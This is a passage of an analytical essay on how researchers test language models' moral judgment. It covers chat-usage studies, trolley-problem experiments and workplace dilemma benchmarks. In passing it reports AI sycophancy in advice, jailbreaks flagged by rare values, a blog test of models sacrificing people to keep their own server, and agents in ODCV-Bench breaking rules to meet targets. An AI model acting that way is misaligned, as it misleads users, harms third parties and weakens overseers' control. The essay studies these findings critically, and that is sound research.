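Records of real use contain a different mix of problems. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations between Claude and users on Anthropic's free and Pro plans, all from one week in February 2025. A language model judged whether Claude's responses in each conversation relied mainly on facts or required significant interpretation. The researchers kept only the second kind, 308,210 conversations, or 44% of the sample. People checked some of the model's judgments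 and found 94% of those accurate.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the remaining conversations and listed the values Claude had expressed. The researchers define a value as any consideration about what matters that seems to guide a response. If a user complains that their job isn't what they expected and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the value might be "personal agency". The method produced 3,307 different values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

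The model also classified how Claude responded to the values that users expressed. Claude supported them in about 43% of the conversations and strongly resisted them in 3.0%, or roughly 9,200. The cases of strong resistance are the closest the data comes to open moral conflict, but that conflict is mostly between Claude and the user. In a typical case, the user wanted something harmful, such as hacking techniques. A utilitarian and a deontologist would usually both want the assistant to refuse, so the 3% does not measure how often ethical theories disagree. Theories could also disagree in a conversation where Claude supported the user throughout, such as one about a reference letter.

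Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a narrower group of conversations, those in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. A classifier identified 37,657 of these, or about 6%, as requests for personal guidance. Of those requests, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance.

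Ethics was one of five smaller categories that made up most of the remaining 24%. Its exact share would tell us little about how often ethical questions come up, because Anthropic assigned each conversation to its most prominent topic. A conversation about whether to report a dishonest boss might well count as career advice.

Anthropic chose to measure one kind of failure, sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and praise. It appeared in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. For example, Claude might accept from a one-sided account that someone's partner was "definitely gaslighting" them. Utilitarianism and deontology seem unlikely to disagree about such a case.

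Other researchers have found similarly undramatic problems. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) examined 593 chatbot outputs and identified 32 ways in which they fell short of users' values. Inattentiveness was the most frequent kind of problem. The chatbot also refused to give information about basic computer training and was too optimistic, saying things like "It's never too late!"

People do sometimes ask for moral verdicts, though. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes conversations in which users repeatedly asked an AI whether their spending, dating, drug use or gaming was acceptable. A typical question was "Am I doing the right thing", and the AI replied with firm judgments about what they should do. Tests that require a verdict therefore resemble some real conversations. But these conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than 200, which allows far more questions and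 second thoughts than a two-option dilemma does.

### Looking for moral conflict in chat records

Two studies come closer to counting moral conflict, both using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, looked at 10,000 opening requests. Of these, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of the 92 contained a tension between values, which is 25% of the advice requests and 0.23% of the sample. Because the sample has so few advice requests, the true proportion among them could plausibly be from about 17% to 35%.

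A tension between values isn't always a moral conflict. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 values, which describes what motivates people without treating any value as good or bad in itself. Someone choosing between a secure job and an adventurous one could count as facing a tension, though neither choice would be wrong. The 0.23% may therefore include many conflicts that aren't moral. It also leaves out moral conflicts that arise later in a conversation or in requests for something other than advice, such as the manager's request for a reference letter.

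Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, looked for serious moral and existential questions to which a religious perspective might be relevant. They extracted about 1.2 million possible questions from 837,989 conversations. One model cut these to about 4,500, a second to about 1,100, and the researchers picked 205 by hand. The finished benchmark, to which they added questions from religious groups and scholars, includes whether friends may lie to each other and how to save a marriage after infidelity.

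The 4,500 questions are less than 0.4% of the original 1.2 million, but they are not a count of moral questions in general, because the first model was instructed to reject generic self-help, anything with explicitly religious wording, and any question that could be answered well without religion.

This study and Anthropic's would also have missed people who simply typed in the trolley problem. Wingate and colleagues told their second model to reject hypothetical questions about what someone would do in a situation, and Anthropic excluded requests for opinions in general terms. Some users surely ask chatbots about the trolley problem, for a philosophy class or out of curiosity, but neither study can show how many.

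To measure disagreement between theories directly, researchers would have to take a random sample of conversations and ask people trained in each theory what the assistant should do. They would also have to record whether one reply could satisfy all the theories. The work would be slow, since real conversations are long and often leave out facts that a theory needs. People trained in the same theory would probably disagree with each other as well.

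### How far the comparison goes

Even without such a study, trolley-style cases are very likely overrepresented if we count papers. A quarter of the papers in the survey used simple cases of this sort. Real use would match that only if about one conversation in four involved something similar, and there is no sign of this in the published records. Only 23 of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's 10,000 requests were advice requests with any kind of value tension.

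The two figures can't be turned into a ratio, such as "a hundred times too common", because one counts papers and the other counts requests, and nobody has counted sacrificial cases among the requests. The comparison also doesn't show that conflicts between ethical theories are rare, since many requests might contain a small conflict between honesty and kindness that no existing study would detect.

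The usage data have other limits. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which notes that Claude's users are not representative of the population. Huang and colleagues covered a single week and used Claude models to identify the values Claude expressed. To protect privacy, they also removed any feature found in only one or a few conversations, so if someone that week had asked Claude about a real choice between one life and five, the published results would probably not show it.

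All of these records also come from chats. An agent that pays invoices or manages files may meet a moral problem halfway through a task, when nobody has asked for advice. Snoswell and colleagues recommend testing models on complete records of what real agents read and do, rather than on excerpts of the morally important moments. Researchers could also use such records to find out how often agents face moral conflict, which they can't learn from chat logs.

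### Why rare cases may deserve extra tests

Overrepresenting rare cases in tests can be justified, because they can account for much of the harm and a random sample contains few of them. A situation that arises once in 100,000 conversations would appear about ten times in a random sample of a million, which is too few to measure how often a model handles it badly. If a bad answer could lead to someone's death, it makes sense to write or collect many more examples.

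Huang and colleagues found that rare values in Claude's responses can point to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A few undesirable values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", appeared in the responses, most of them in about 0.01% of the conversations, or around 30 out of 308,210. The researchers passed these possible jailbreaks on to Anthropic's safety teams.

In Anthropic's guidance study, users asked high-stakes questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, and some said they were using AI because they could not afford or reach a professional. These questions don't have the structure of a trolley problem, where someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. When a parent asks about a dose, the danger is that the assistant gets the facts wrong or sounds so confident that the parent doesn't call a doctor.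 Anthropic plans to create tests for such high-stakes areas, and the argument from rare but serious harm directly supports those tests.

Anthropic also tests its models on deliberately difficult conversations. It took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through a feedback button, and had a newer model continue each one as though it had written the earlier replies. This is harder than starting afresh, because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. The scores measure how the new model handles a kind of pressure that users really apply, not how often it is sycophantic in normal use.

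The case for trolley problems is less direct. A model that advised a hospital on sharing out a scarce drug could face a choice between one patient and five, much like the doctors in Foot's example. Sacrificial cases would belong in a test of that model, along with uncertain prognoses and colleagues it could consult. For an assistant that mostly drafts letters and answers career questions, the stakes alone don't justify giving trolley problems a quarter of the attention. To justify that share, its answers to them would have to predict what it does in ordinary work.

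## What trolley experiments on language models found

A model's answers to trolley problems can predict how it behaves in ordinary work only if those answers are reasonably stable. Researchers have tested dozens of models, and some results recur. Most of the models would throw the switch to save five people, and when a car must hit one of two groups, they usually spare the larger one. Other conclusions, including the claim that more capable models are becoming utilitarian, depend heavily on how researchers word the question and which answers they accept.

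### Driving dilemmas and exaggerated preferences

The largest experiments replace the tram with a self-driving car. They build on the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world whom a car should spare in an unavoidable accident and collected nearly 40 million decisions. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models on similar dilemmas. Each model answered between 5,000 and 50,000 of them and had to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2" each time.

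The cases varied nine attributes, such as age, the number of people in each group and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. The researchers calculated how much each attribute influenced the choices. A value of 0.6 for group size means roughly that the larger group was 60 percentage points more likely to survive than the smaller one, while a value of zero means that the attribute made no difference.

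Models often had the same preferences as people, but stronger. The GPT-4 models scored above 0.9 for sparing humans over pets and for sparing larger groups, compared with about 0.6 for people. They scored 0.4 for sparing women over men, while people scored 0.1. Some models had preferences opposite to people's. Claude 3 Opus, for example, favoured passengers over pedestrians and less fit people over fitter ones.

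The word "exaggerated" could mislead here, because the human figure averages people who disagree. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people always spare the larger group and 20% always spare the smaller one. The human value is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that always spares the larger group gets 1.0, even though it makes the same choices as 80% of people. So a high value may only show that the model answers consistently, as a single person might. That could still matter, since everyone who consults the model would get the same answer.

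Larger open models' judgments were generally closer to people's, but updates did not reliably bring them closer. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (0.7 in their direction), and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models' judgments match people's well when prompts are in some languages and poorly when they are in others.

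### Reasons before and after the answer

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied how models explain their choices between two groups, because the choice alone doesn't reveal why the model made it. They wrote 640 short cases about a car with failed brakes, varying the age, gender, fitness, social status and number of the people at risk. Models either reasoned step by step before choosing, or chose first and explained afterwards.

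Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then matched each explanation to a list of 16 kinds of reason. Eight of these counted as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the most years of life. The other eight counted as deontological, and they included treating people equally, protecting the vulnerable and choosing at random. In simplified form, the score for an explanation is:

gap = (C − D) / (C + D + O)

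C, D and O are the total weights of the consequentialist, deontological and other reasons in a model's explanation. The first reason has a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on. If a model mentions the number of lives (consequentialist) first and equal treatment (deontological) second, the gap is (1 − ½) / (1 + ½), or about 0.33. A wholly consequentialist explanation scores 1 and a wholly deontological one scores −1.

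| Average across models | Reasons, then answer | Answer, then reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Chose the larger group, when sizes differed | 79.2% | 64.1% |

Samway and colleagues conclude that models favour deontological reasons while deciding and shift toward consequentialist ones when explaining a decision they have already made. The averages support the shift, but they don't really show that models favour deontological reasons while deciding. The average at that stage is 0.052, which is slightly on the consequentialist side, so the early reasons are deontological only in comparison with the later ones.

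The second row of the table is more surprising because models that reasoned first gave more deontological reasons, yet saved the larger group more often. We might expect the opposite if the reasons expressed the theories they are named after. This may be partly because models that appealed more to equal treatment also tended to save more people. If every life counts equally, five lives count for more than one. But counting everyone equally is also part of the definition of utilitarianism, and the researchers acknowledge that many of their 16 reasons could belong to either theory.

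The same problem affects Samway and colleagues' finding about group size. Models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal and more consequentialist ones when they were unequal, and the contrast was sharper in more capable models. They take this as a sign that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation, but a model that followed a single theory throughout could produce at least some of the shift. When the groups are equal, a utilitarian who counts only lives might suggest choosing at random, which the list classes as deontological.

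The researchers also tested six reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in text before answering. They compared four of them with similar ordinary models, and the other two, Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, with themselves with reasoning mode turned off. With reasoning, all six chose the larger group more often, by 2 to 29 percentage points, and five gave more consequentialist reasons. This fits other researchers' earlier suspicion that reasoning and utilitarianism are linked.

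### The "utilitarian turn"

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, about the switch and the footbridge. Because o1-mini gave decidedly more utilitarian answers, they argued that ChatGPT becomes more utilitarian as it gets smarter. Such a general shift would matter because people listen to chatbots. In an earlier experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, found that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influenced users' judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot.

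The evidence for the shift came from a single prompt per dilemma. The prompt for the switch case began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and asked for only a yes or no and the number of deaths. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, March 2026) repeated the experiment with four OpenAI models and added three variations. One offered "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No", another described the scenario in full instead of naming it, and the third asked whether pulling the lever, or pushing the man, is morally permissible.

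The table gives the percentage of yes answers, first for the switch and then for the footbridge, with 100 answers behind each figure:

| Model | Original prompt | Options reversed | Scenario described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 / 0 | 14 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 / 7 | 88 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 / 2 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 71 | 100 / 53 |
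| o3 (reasoning) | 86 / 5 | 94 / 6 | 94 / 43 | 97 / 9 |

The shift toward utilitarian answers disappears in the switch case. GPT-4o rarely said yes or no to the original prompt. In 69% of its answers, it refused or discussed the problem without choosing. When the prompt described the scenario, GPT-4o chose to pull the lever every time. GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, made the same choice every time on the original prompt.

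Some of the shift toward utilitarian answers remains in the footbridge case. When the prompt described the scenario, the two reasoning models endorsed pushing the man in 71% and 43% of answers, and the other two never did. The pattern is less clear when the prompt asked whether pushing him was permissible, because o3 dropped to 9% and GPT-4o-mini rose to 92%. GPT-4o-mini's answers are hard to interpret, since in the switch case it still answered "yes" after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

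The share of GPT-4o's answers to the original switch question that were yes fell from 30% on March 5 to 14% on March 14, even though the prompt, model version and settings were the same. Himmelreich suspects the cause was a change in the software that OpenAI runs around the model.

Himmelreich suggests that models have a utilitarian "default" rather than a utilitarian turn. This seems too strong for GPT-4o. When the prompt described the scenarios, GPT-4o threw the switch every time and never pushed the man off the footbridge. A utilitarian would push him. Thomson defended throwing the switch but refusing to push in 1985, and the doctrine of double effect implies the same, so GPT-4o's answers look utilitarian only if the footbridge case is ignored. Even agreeing to push would show at most a willingness to harm someone for a greater good, which is only one part of utilitarian thinking.

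The permissibility question is also more than a rewording, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

All four models are now fairly old. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* tests newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its thinking mode on and off. Turning it on changed between 1% and 9% of verdicts. The ethical theories that the models named as their own did not shift in a common direction. DeepSeek's model moved toward utilitarianism, while GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and the deontological labels more often.

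This is limited evidence against a general shift toward utilitarianism. Only 15 of the 100 cases were trolley problems, and average thinking per answer ranged from 33 tokens (fragments of words) for Claude to 2,639 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In their two Qwen 3 comparisons, Samway and colleagues also tested the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. With the mode on, its reasons were more consequentialist, but the model chose the larger group only 2 and 5 percentage points more often. It already did so more than 90% of the time with the mode off, so there was little room for an increase. The three largest increases, of 16 to 29 points, came from pairs of models with different training, which may account for part of the difference.

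### How far wording moves a verdict

Some changes in wording greatly change models' verdicts. *Pull or Not to Pull?* tested 14 models on 27 trolley problems from a web game, each under ten moral framings, such as "guided by utilitarianism". Models pulled the lever in 66% of cases with no theory assigned, 37% when told to follow the law and 31% when told to be loyal to family. Each percentage is based on 378 answers, so chance can't explain differences this large.

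Telling models to follow deontology barely changed the rate, which was 63%, but it made their explanations contradict their answers in 14% of cases, more than under any other framing. For example, an explanation might include the rule that one must never harm the innocent, even though the answer was to pull the lever.

The share of yes answers doesn't reliably measure utilitarianism, because saying yes has a different moral meaning in different levels of the web game, *Absurd Trolley Problems*. One level is the classic switch, but in others the player can save five lobsters, pay a bribe to save a rich man, or deal with a trolley heading toward nothing. Some of the printed descriptions also conflict. In one place the player can save a best friend by killing one stranger, and in another by killing five.

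*Incoherent by Design?* reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote four scenarios, none of them trolley problems, including one about telling a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. Three small open models answered three versions of each scenario for each of three ethical theories, giving 108 answers. The researchers translated the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs.

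Under deontology, 7 of 9 pairs (78%) conflicted in the dementia scenario, compared with 25% of pairs across all four scenarios. The reported utilitarian average is 22%, but the individual results give 7 of 36 pairs, or 19%.

Some of these conflicts are also doubtful. One version of the dementia question stresses that lying violates a duty, and another stresses that telling the truth would put a rule above protecting a vulnerable person, so the two versions are about different acts. In one worked example, the morality of the lie depends on motives and consequences in the first answer, and on weighing honesty against harm in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues count this pair as a conflict because the formulas don't fully match, but a sensible person could accept both answers.

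Larger and newer models seem more consistent when only the phrasing changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* includes ten scenarios in two phrasings each, and every model gave the same verdict for both phrasings on at least nine of the ten. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests a distinction between rephrasing a scenario, which may have little effect on current models, and changing what the model is asked to do. In Himmelreich's experiment, the large changes in answers came from describing the scenario instead of naming it, or from asking about permission instead of advice.

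### What a forced choice hides

Researchers who want a clear verdict often press models for one. *Pull or Not to Pull?* used a prompt instructing models to answer "without evasion" and switched off safety filters where possible. Samway and colleagues asked again, up to ten times, whenever a model refused or used the wrong format. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, so the retries probably didn't change the results much, but they removed any hesitation from the data.

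Some models do hesitate to choose when the format allows it. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reports on 31 open-ended answers to trolley problems from one small Meta model. Several contained no verdict. In one, the model concluded that the decision depends on a person's own moral perspective, but still stated a confidence of 8, about the same as when it did choose.

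*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested hesitation more directly, using 14 pairs of imaginary patients from an earlier experiment on people. Each patient had an age, a drinking habit and a number of dependents, and only one kidney was available. The pairs are closer to Foot's example of the scarce drug than to sacrificial dilemmas, because nobody is harmed to save several others.

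When the only options were the two patients, people chose the less popular one 17% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6% of the time. When flipping a coin was also an option, many people chose it on almost every pair, but the models very rarely did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used the coin more than any other model, used it far less often than people. Replacing the coin with "I need more information" or "Both patients deserve the kidney" made little difference for most models.

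Adding an option revealed a difference that the forced choice had hidden. With only two options, a person who would rather flip a coin and a model that is never uncertain can give identical answers.

The difference is harder to interpret. Dickerson and colleagues treat a coin flip as indecision. But someone might also decide to flip a coin because it gives both patients a fair chance, a choice Samway and colleagues would have classed as deontological. In a Penn State press release, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may flip coins because they don't want to accept agency. If so, it isn't obvious that models should copy them.

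The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. This made the models better at predicting what people would choose. When there was no coin, accuracy rose from 58% to 77% in the best case. When a coin was available, the trained models began to flip it, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice.

Penn State's September 2026 press release describes AI chatbots in general as having "unwarranted confidence when there is no clear right answer", but the models in the study date from 2024 and 2025. The models also had to reply in a fixed format, which may discourage open-ended hedging like GPT-4o's in Himmelreich's experiment.

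Himmelreich argues that refusals shouldn't count as moral judgments, since a safety rule may have triggered them. That seems right if researchers want to know which theory a model follows. But refusals are relevant to how an assistant treats its users, because declining to say whether to push a man off a bridge is still a response to the person who asked.

### From a test to a public claim

*Jev Meets the Trolley Problem* (Landes, 2026), a software developer's blog post published in October, showed how quickly a trolley experiment can turn into a claim about a model's character. Landes tested 14 "decision models", a new kind of model that outputs a choice and a probability instead of text. In the classic switch case, most of them pulled the lever, as most people do. Landes then put the model's own server on the side track and twenty people on the main track, and asked the question in 24 wordings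 and two orders.

Jev, the best known of these models, kept its server and let the twenty people die in 16 of the 48 versions. Eight of the other thirteen models did so more often, one of them in 47 versions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna never did. Landes wrote that most of the others were "worse" than Jev.

Landes ran each version three times, averaged the scores for pulling the lever, and counted an average of 0.5 or below as keeping the server. An average of 0.49 counts the same as 0.01, so the method doesn't support the conclusion that a third of the time Jev would rather kill twenty people than lose its server. In an earlier test with five people, Jev scored about 0.69 on one wording and 0.39 on a shorter one that mentioned the loss of the server first. This looks more like sensitivity to wording than a settled wish to survive.

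Landes gives most of the necessary warnings in the notes. The 48 versions aren't independent trials, the counts don't establish a ranking, and the two wordings differ in more than one way. Another reason for caution is that an untuned model, included as a baseline, kept its server in 10 of the 48 versions, more often than four of the trained models did. Producing these answers therefore doesn't seem to require training as a decision model.

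A test for self-preservation would have to change whose server is on the track and keep everything else the same. If the model lets twenty people die to save a stranger's server as well as its own, self-preservation doesn't explain the choice.

### LaCroix's objection

In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2022) argues that many tests of this kind rest on a mistake about what moral dilemmas are for. A benchmark is a dataset together with a way of scoring performance on it. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, works as a benchmark because there is a fact about what each photograph shows. A moral dilemma has no right answer "by design", so LaCroix considers it a category mistake to use one to check whether a machine is ethical.

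On this view, philosophers use dilemmas to draw conditional conclusions about which principle explains a given set of intuitions, so the trolley problem doesn't establish that throwing the switch is right.

Researchers need right answers to score against, and they often take them from surveys. *A Category Mistake*, a shorter version of LaCroix's case on the Blog of the APA, argues that these researchers wanted to know what is ethically correct but measured what most survey respondents said they preferred. A company could then advertise a car as ethical because its choices match a survey.

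LaCroix accepts that social acceptance is the best standard available if there are no moral facts, but objects that researchers often present a result about public opinion as if it were a result about ethics. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which LaCroix wrote with the computer scientist Sasha Luccioni, goes further and argues that ethics can't be benchmarked at all.

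In their driving experiments, bin Ahmad and Takemoto measured each model's distance from average human preferences and wrote that larger models generally make "better ethical decisions". But people in the Moral Machine preferred to save fit people over less fit ones (0.2) and people of high status over people of low status (0.3). A model that matched people on the other seven attributes but ignored fitness and status would have a distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²), or about 0.36. A model that shared those two preferences as well would have a distance of zero and rank as better on this measure, though few ethicists would agree.

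LaCroix's claim about right answers is too sweeping, because some trolley-style cases have answers that nearly everyone accepts. In Thomson's transplant case, for example, recommending the operation would be a bad answer by almost any standard. The objection is strongest against scoring models on contested cases, which researchers tend to select when they look for disagreement between theories.

It also doesn't apply to everyone who uses dilemmas. Samway and colleagues warn that their results don't show which moral framework is better. *TPvG* (2026), which tests models on scenarios about self-benefit and harm, states that its purpose is to diagnose how outputs change with the task's format, not to certify models as morally competent.

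### What a controlled pair can show

The best defence of trolley experiments starts from something LaCroix concedes, that varying a case can reveal which feature changes people's intuitions. Researchers can do the same with a model by giving it two cases that differ in one respect and comparing the answers:

effect of a feature = share of yes answers with it − share of yes answers without it

Researchers can change a feature of a dilemma and see whether a model's choices change, without knowing the right answer to either version. Fränken and colleagues did this by varying whether a harm was a means or a side effect. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models and varied three features: how the prompt presents the consequences, how emotional the situation is, and how close the people in it are to each other. Nearly all of the models changed their choices significantly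 in response. Such a result can show, for example, that a model treats friends and strangers differently, but it doesn't show whether the model should.

This defence is sound, but the effect of a feature can depend on the format as much as a single verdict does. Himmelreich's table allows a check. Subtracting the footbridge figure from the switch figure shows how much the change of case mattered to each model:

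| Model | Original prompt | Options reversed | Scenario described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 | 88 | 100 | 8 |
| o3-mini | 98 | 98 | 29 | 47 |
| o3 | 81 | 88 | 51 | 88 |

A researcher who used only the original prompt would conclude that the difference between the switch and the footbridge has little effect on GPT-4o's responses and a very large effect on o3-mini's. With the scenario described, they would conclude the opposite. This is partly because o3-mini refused to answer the original footbridge prompt 86% of the time. Researchers should therefore test each controlled pair with several wordings and report refusals separately. An effect that keeps its direction and rough size across the wordings is much more likely to reflect something about the model.

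The switch and the footbridge are also a poor pair for this purpose because several things change at once. On the footbridge, someone pushes a man with their own hands, uses his body as a means, and endangers him when he was previously safe. Thomson's version with the looping track is better because it makes the workman's body necessary to stop the trolley but keeps the switch.

Controlled pairs can support some comparisons between models, such as that one model's verdicts change with the order of the options and another's don't. This ranks the models by stability, but De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that a model can become more stable without its judgment improving. To call either model more ethical, we would need an independent reason to think its answers are better.

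Given the objection and the reply, trolley problems have a modest use. They are a convenient way to test whether a particular feature affects a model's answers, because philosophers have already worked out which features to vary and psychologists have collected human answers for comparison. But the method doesn't require a trolley. A researcher could give an assistant the same request for a reference letter twice, once for a job that involves making payments and once for one that doesn't, and see whether the double payment appears in the letter.

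## Duty against outcome in ordinary work tasks

An assistant that drafts emails and looks up records faces a conflict between ethical theories whenever a user wants it to break a rule for a good cause. Benchmarks built from such requests resemble everyday assistant decisions much more closely than trolley problems do. But evaluators can easily mistake a model's obedience or caution for adherence to an ethical theory.

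### Philosophy Bench

Benedict Brady's 2026 Philosophy Bench tests models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 100 everyday scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) classify each response by majority vote as leaning towards deontology or consequentialism.

In one scenario, a vice president of sales demands confidential customer data before a deadline. The duty is owed to the customers, who have no say in the conversation. The competing outcome is presumably a deal that depends on the deadline.

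In another, a doctor wants to enrol a minor in a cancer study by bypassing the protocol, the written rules on who may take part and how. The case for breaking the rules looks stronger this time, since the treatment may help a sick child. But a utilitarian would also have to consider that the study may exclude minors because nobody knows a safe dose for them, and that a breach could spoil results that later patients depend on.

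In both scenarios, an assistant has options between obeying and refusing. It could offer the executive anonymised totals, or help the doctor find out whether the child can get the treatment some other way. The outcomes are also uncertain, unlike those of a trolley-style case, since nobody in the hospital knows whether the drug will work.

Claude models from version 4.5 onwards were the most deontological, and Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would break a duty. Claude stood out most on honesty, where it tended to refuse a task rather than break the norm. xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist of the leading models and carried out requests that others refused, with little moral reflection. OpenAI's GPT-5 models made the fewest outright mistakes (12.8%), but they mostly avoided moral language and relied on what the user wanted. Newer models have since replaced most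 of these, so the ranking may already be out of date.

The three judges come from model families that were also tested. A majority vote stops any one judge from deciding a result by favouring its own family, but it can't correct a bias that all three share. For example, if all three treat talk of principles as a sign of deontology, they would have little basis for classifying a GPT-5 response that contains no moral language.

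Brady also used the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) to tell the models to reason from duties or from consequences. Telling them to reason from duties made them much more sceptical of arguments that the end justifies the means. Telling them to reason from consequences had a weaker effect in the other direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most. It also refused more often after either instruction, so any reminder of ethics seems to make it more likely to refuse.

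The trolley results in *Pull or Not to Pull?* showed the opposite pattern. Telling models to be utilitarian changed their answers much more than telling them to follow deontology did. The two experiments used different models and prompts, so the difference may not be due to the kind of case. Still, anyone who had seen only the trolley results would have guessed wrong about which instruction has more effect in ordinary requests.

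### Whose outcome?

In some workplace tests, "outcome" means the employer's operational goal, which is much narrower than the outcomes utilitarianism considers. *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) has models choose as a manager would between a harmful action that achieves an operational goal and a safe action that achieves less. If the harmful action would injure some workers and raise output, a utilitarian would count the injuries as well as the output, and would often choose the safe action. A model that chooses the harmful action is putting the employer's target above people's welfare, which neither utilitarianism nor duty-based ethics recommends.

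The Outcome-Driven Constraint Violation Benchmark (ODCV-Bench) gives AI agents 40 multi-step scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. Heise's *Goal or Rules* reports that on average the agents broke rules in 30 to 50% of the scenarios to reach the target. This is worrying, especially since the benchmark tests what agents do rather than what they say they would do. But it isn't evidence that the agents are consequentialists, because an agent that falsifies a safety record to meet a delivery target improves the company's figures and may well make the world worse.

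The sales executive's request has some of the same ambiguity. A missed deadline may do less harm than leaked customer data, in which case a utilitarian would refuse too.

### One score for two different assistants

A researcher who wants to rank models has to reduce a large number of responses to something simpler. Suppose they score each deontological response as −1, each consequentialist one as +1 and each compromise as 0. They average the scores over the scenarios an assistant answers, then reduce the result according to how often it refuses or evades the question:

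score = mean × (1 − rate of refusal or evasion)

Here are two invented assistants that have each received 200 requests:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological responses | 70 | 90 |
| Compromises | 20 | 63 |
| Consequentialist responses | 10 | 27 |
| Refusals and evasions | 100 | 20 |
| Mean of the answered requests | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Rate of refusal or evasion | 50% | 10% |
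| Score | −0.30 | −0.315 |

The final scores are almost identical, but the assistants are very different to work with. Assistant A takes a strict position when it answers and gives half of its users no answer, while Assistant B answers nearly everyone and often finds a compromise.

The multiplication has the same effect as scoring every evasion zero. Assistant A's answers total −60, and dividing that by all 200 requests gives −0.30. A compromise also scores zero, so the formula gives "I can't help with that" the same score as a workable alternative.

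It is hard to decide whether to count refusals as evasions in this setting. When an assistant tells the executive that it won't hand over the data because the customers never agreed, the refusal is the deontological answer. If the researcher gave every refusal and evasion a −1 instead, Assistant A would score −0.80 and Assistant B −0.415, and they would no longer look alike. The choice matters a good deal for a model like Claude that prefers to refuse outright. It would be better to publish the counts separately and distinguish refusals that give a moral reason from those that don't.

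### What a refusal reveals

Even with separate counts, a researcher can't easily tell which theory an act came from. Grok, for example, was labeled consequentialist largely because it did what users asked. In both scenarios above, the user wants the rule broken, so an assistant that simply obeys will give the "consequentialist" response without considering any consequences.

Requests of other kinds would help. The doctor might ask for help turning a child away under the protocol, in a case where an exception would clearly do more good. The executive might want the customer data out of curiosity, which breaks a duty and benefits nobody else. This is how four simple kinds of assistant would respond, assuming that everyone agrees about the outcomes:

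| Request | Utilitarian | Deontological | Obedient | Cautious about anything moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break a rule, better outcome | Complies | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |
| Keep a rule, worse outcome | Refuses | Complies | Complies | Refuses |
| Break a rule, worse outcome | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |

A test with only the first kind of request can't distinguish the utilitarian assistant from the obedient one, or the deontological assistant from the cautious one. A test with all three kinds can distinguish all four. Some evidence suggests that Grok behaves like the obedient assistant. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* reports that in a different test, "Blind Refusal", Grok was willing to help with harmless requests and didn't refuse many obviously harmful ones either.

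Refusals are harder to interpret than compliance because they can have more causes. Suppose Claude won't write a reference letter that hides the colleague's double payment. It may treat deception as forbidden, or it may expect the letter to harm the new employer. Its maker may have trained it to refuse such requests. Or its honesty may be closer to a character trait that also leads it to admit its own mistakes.

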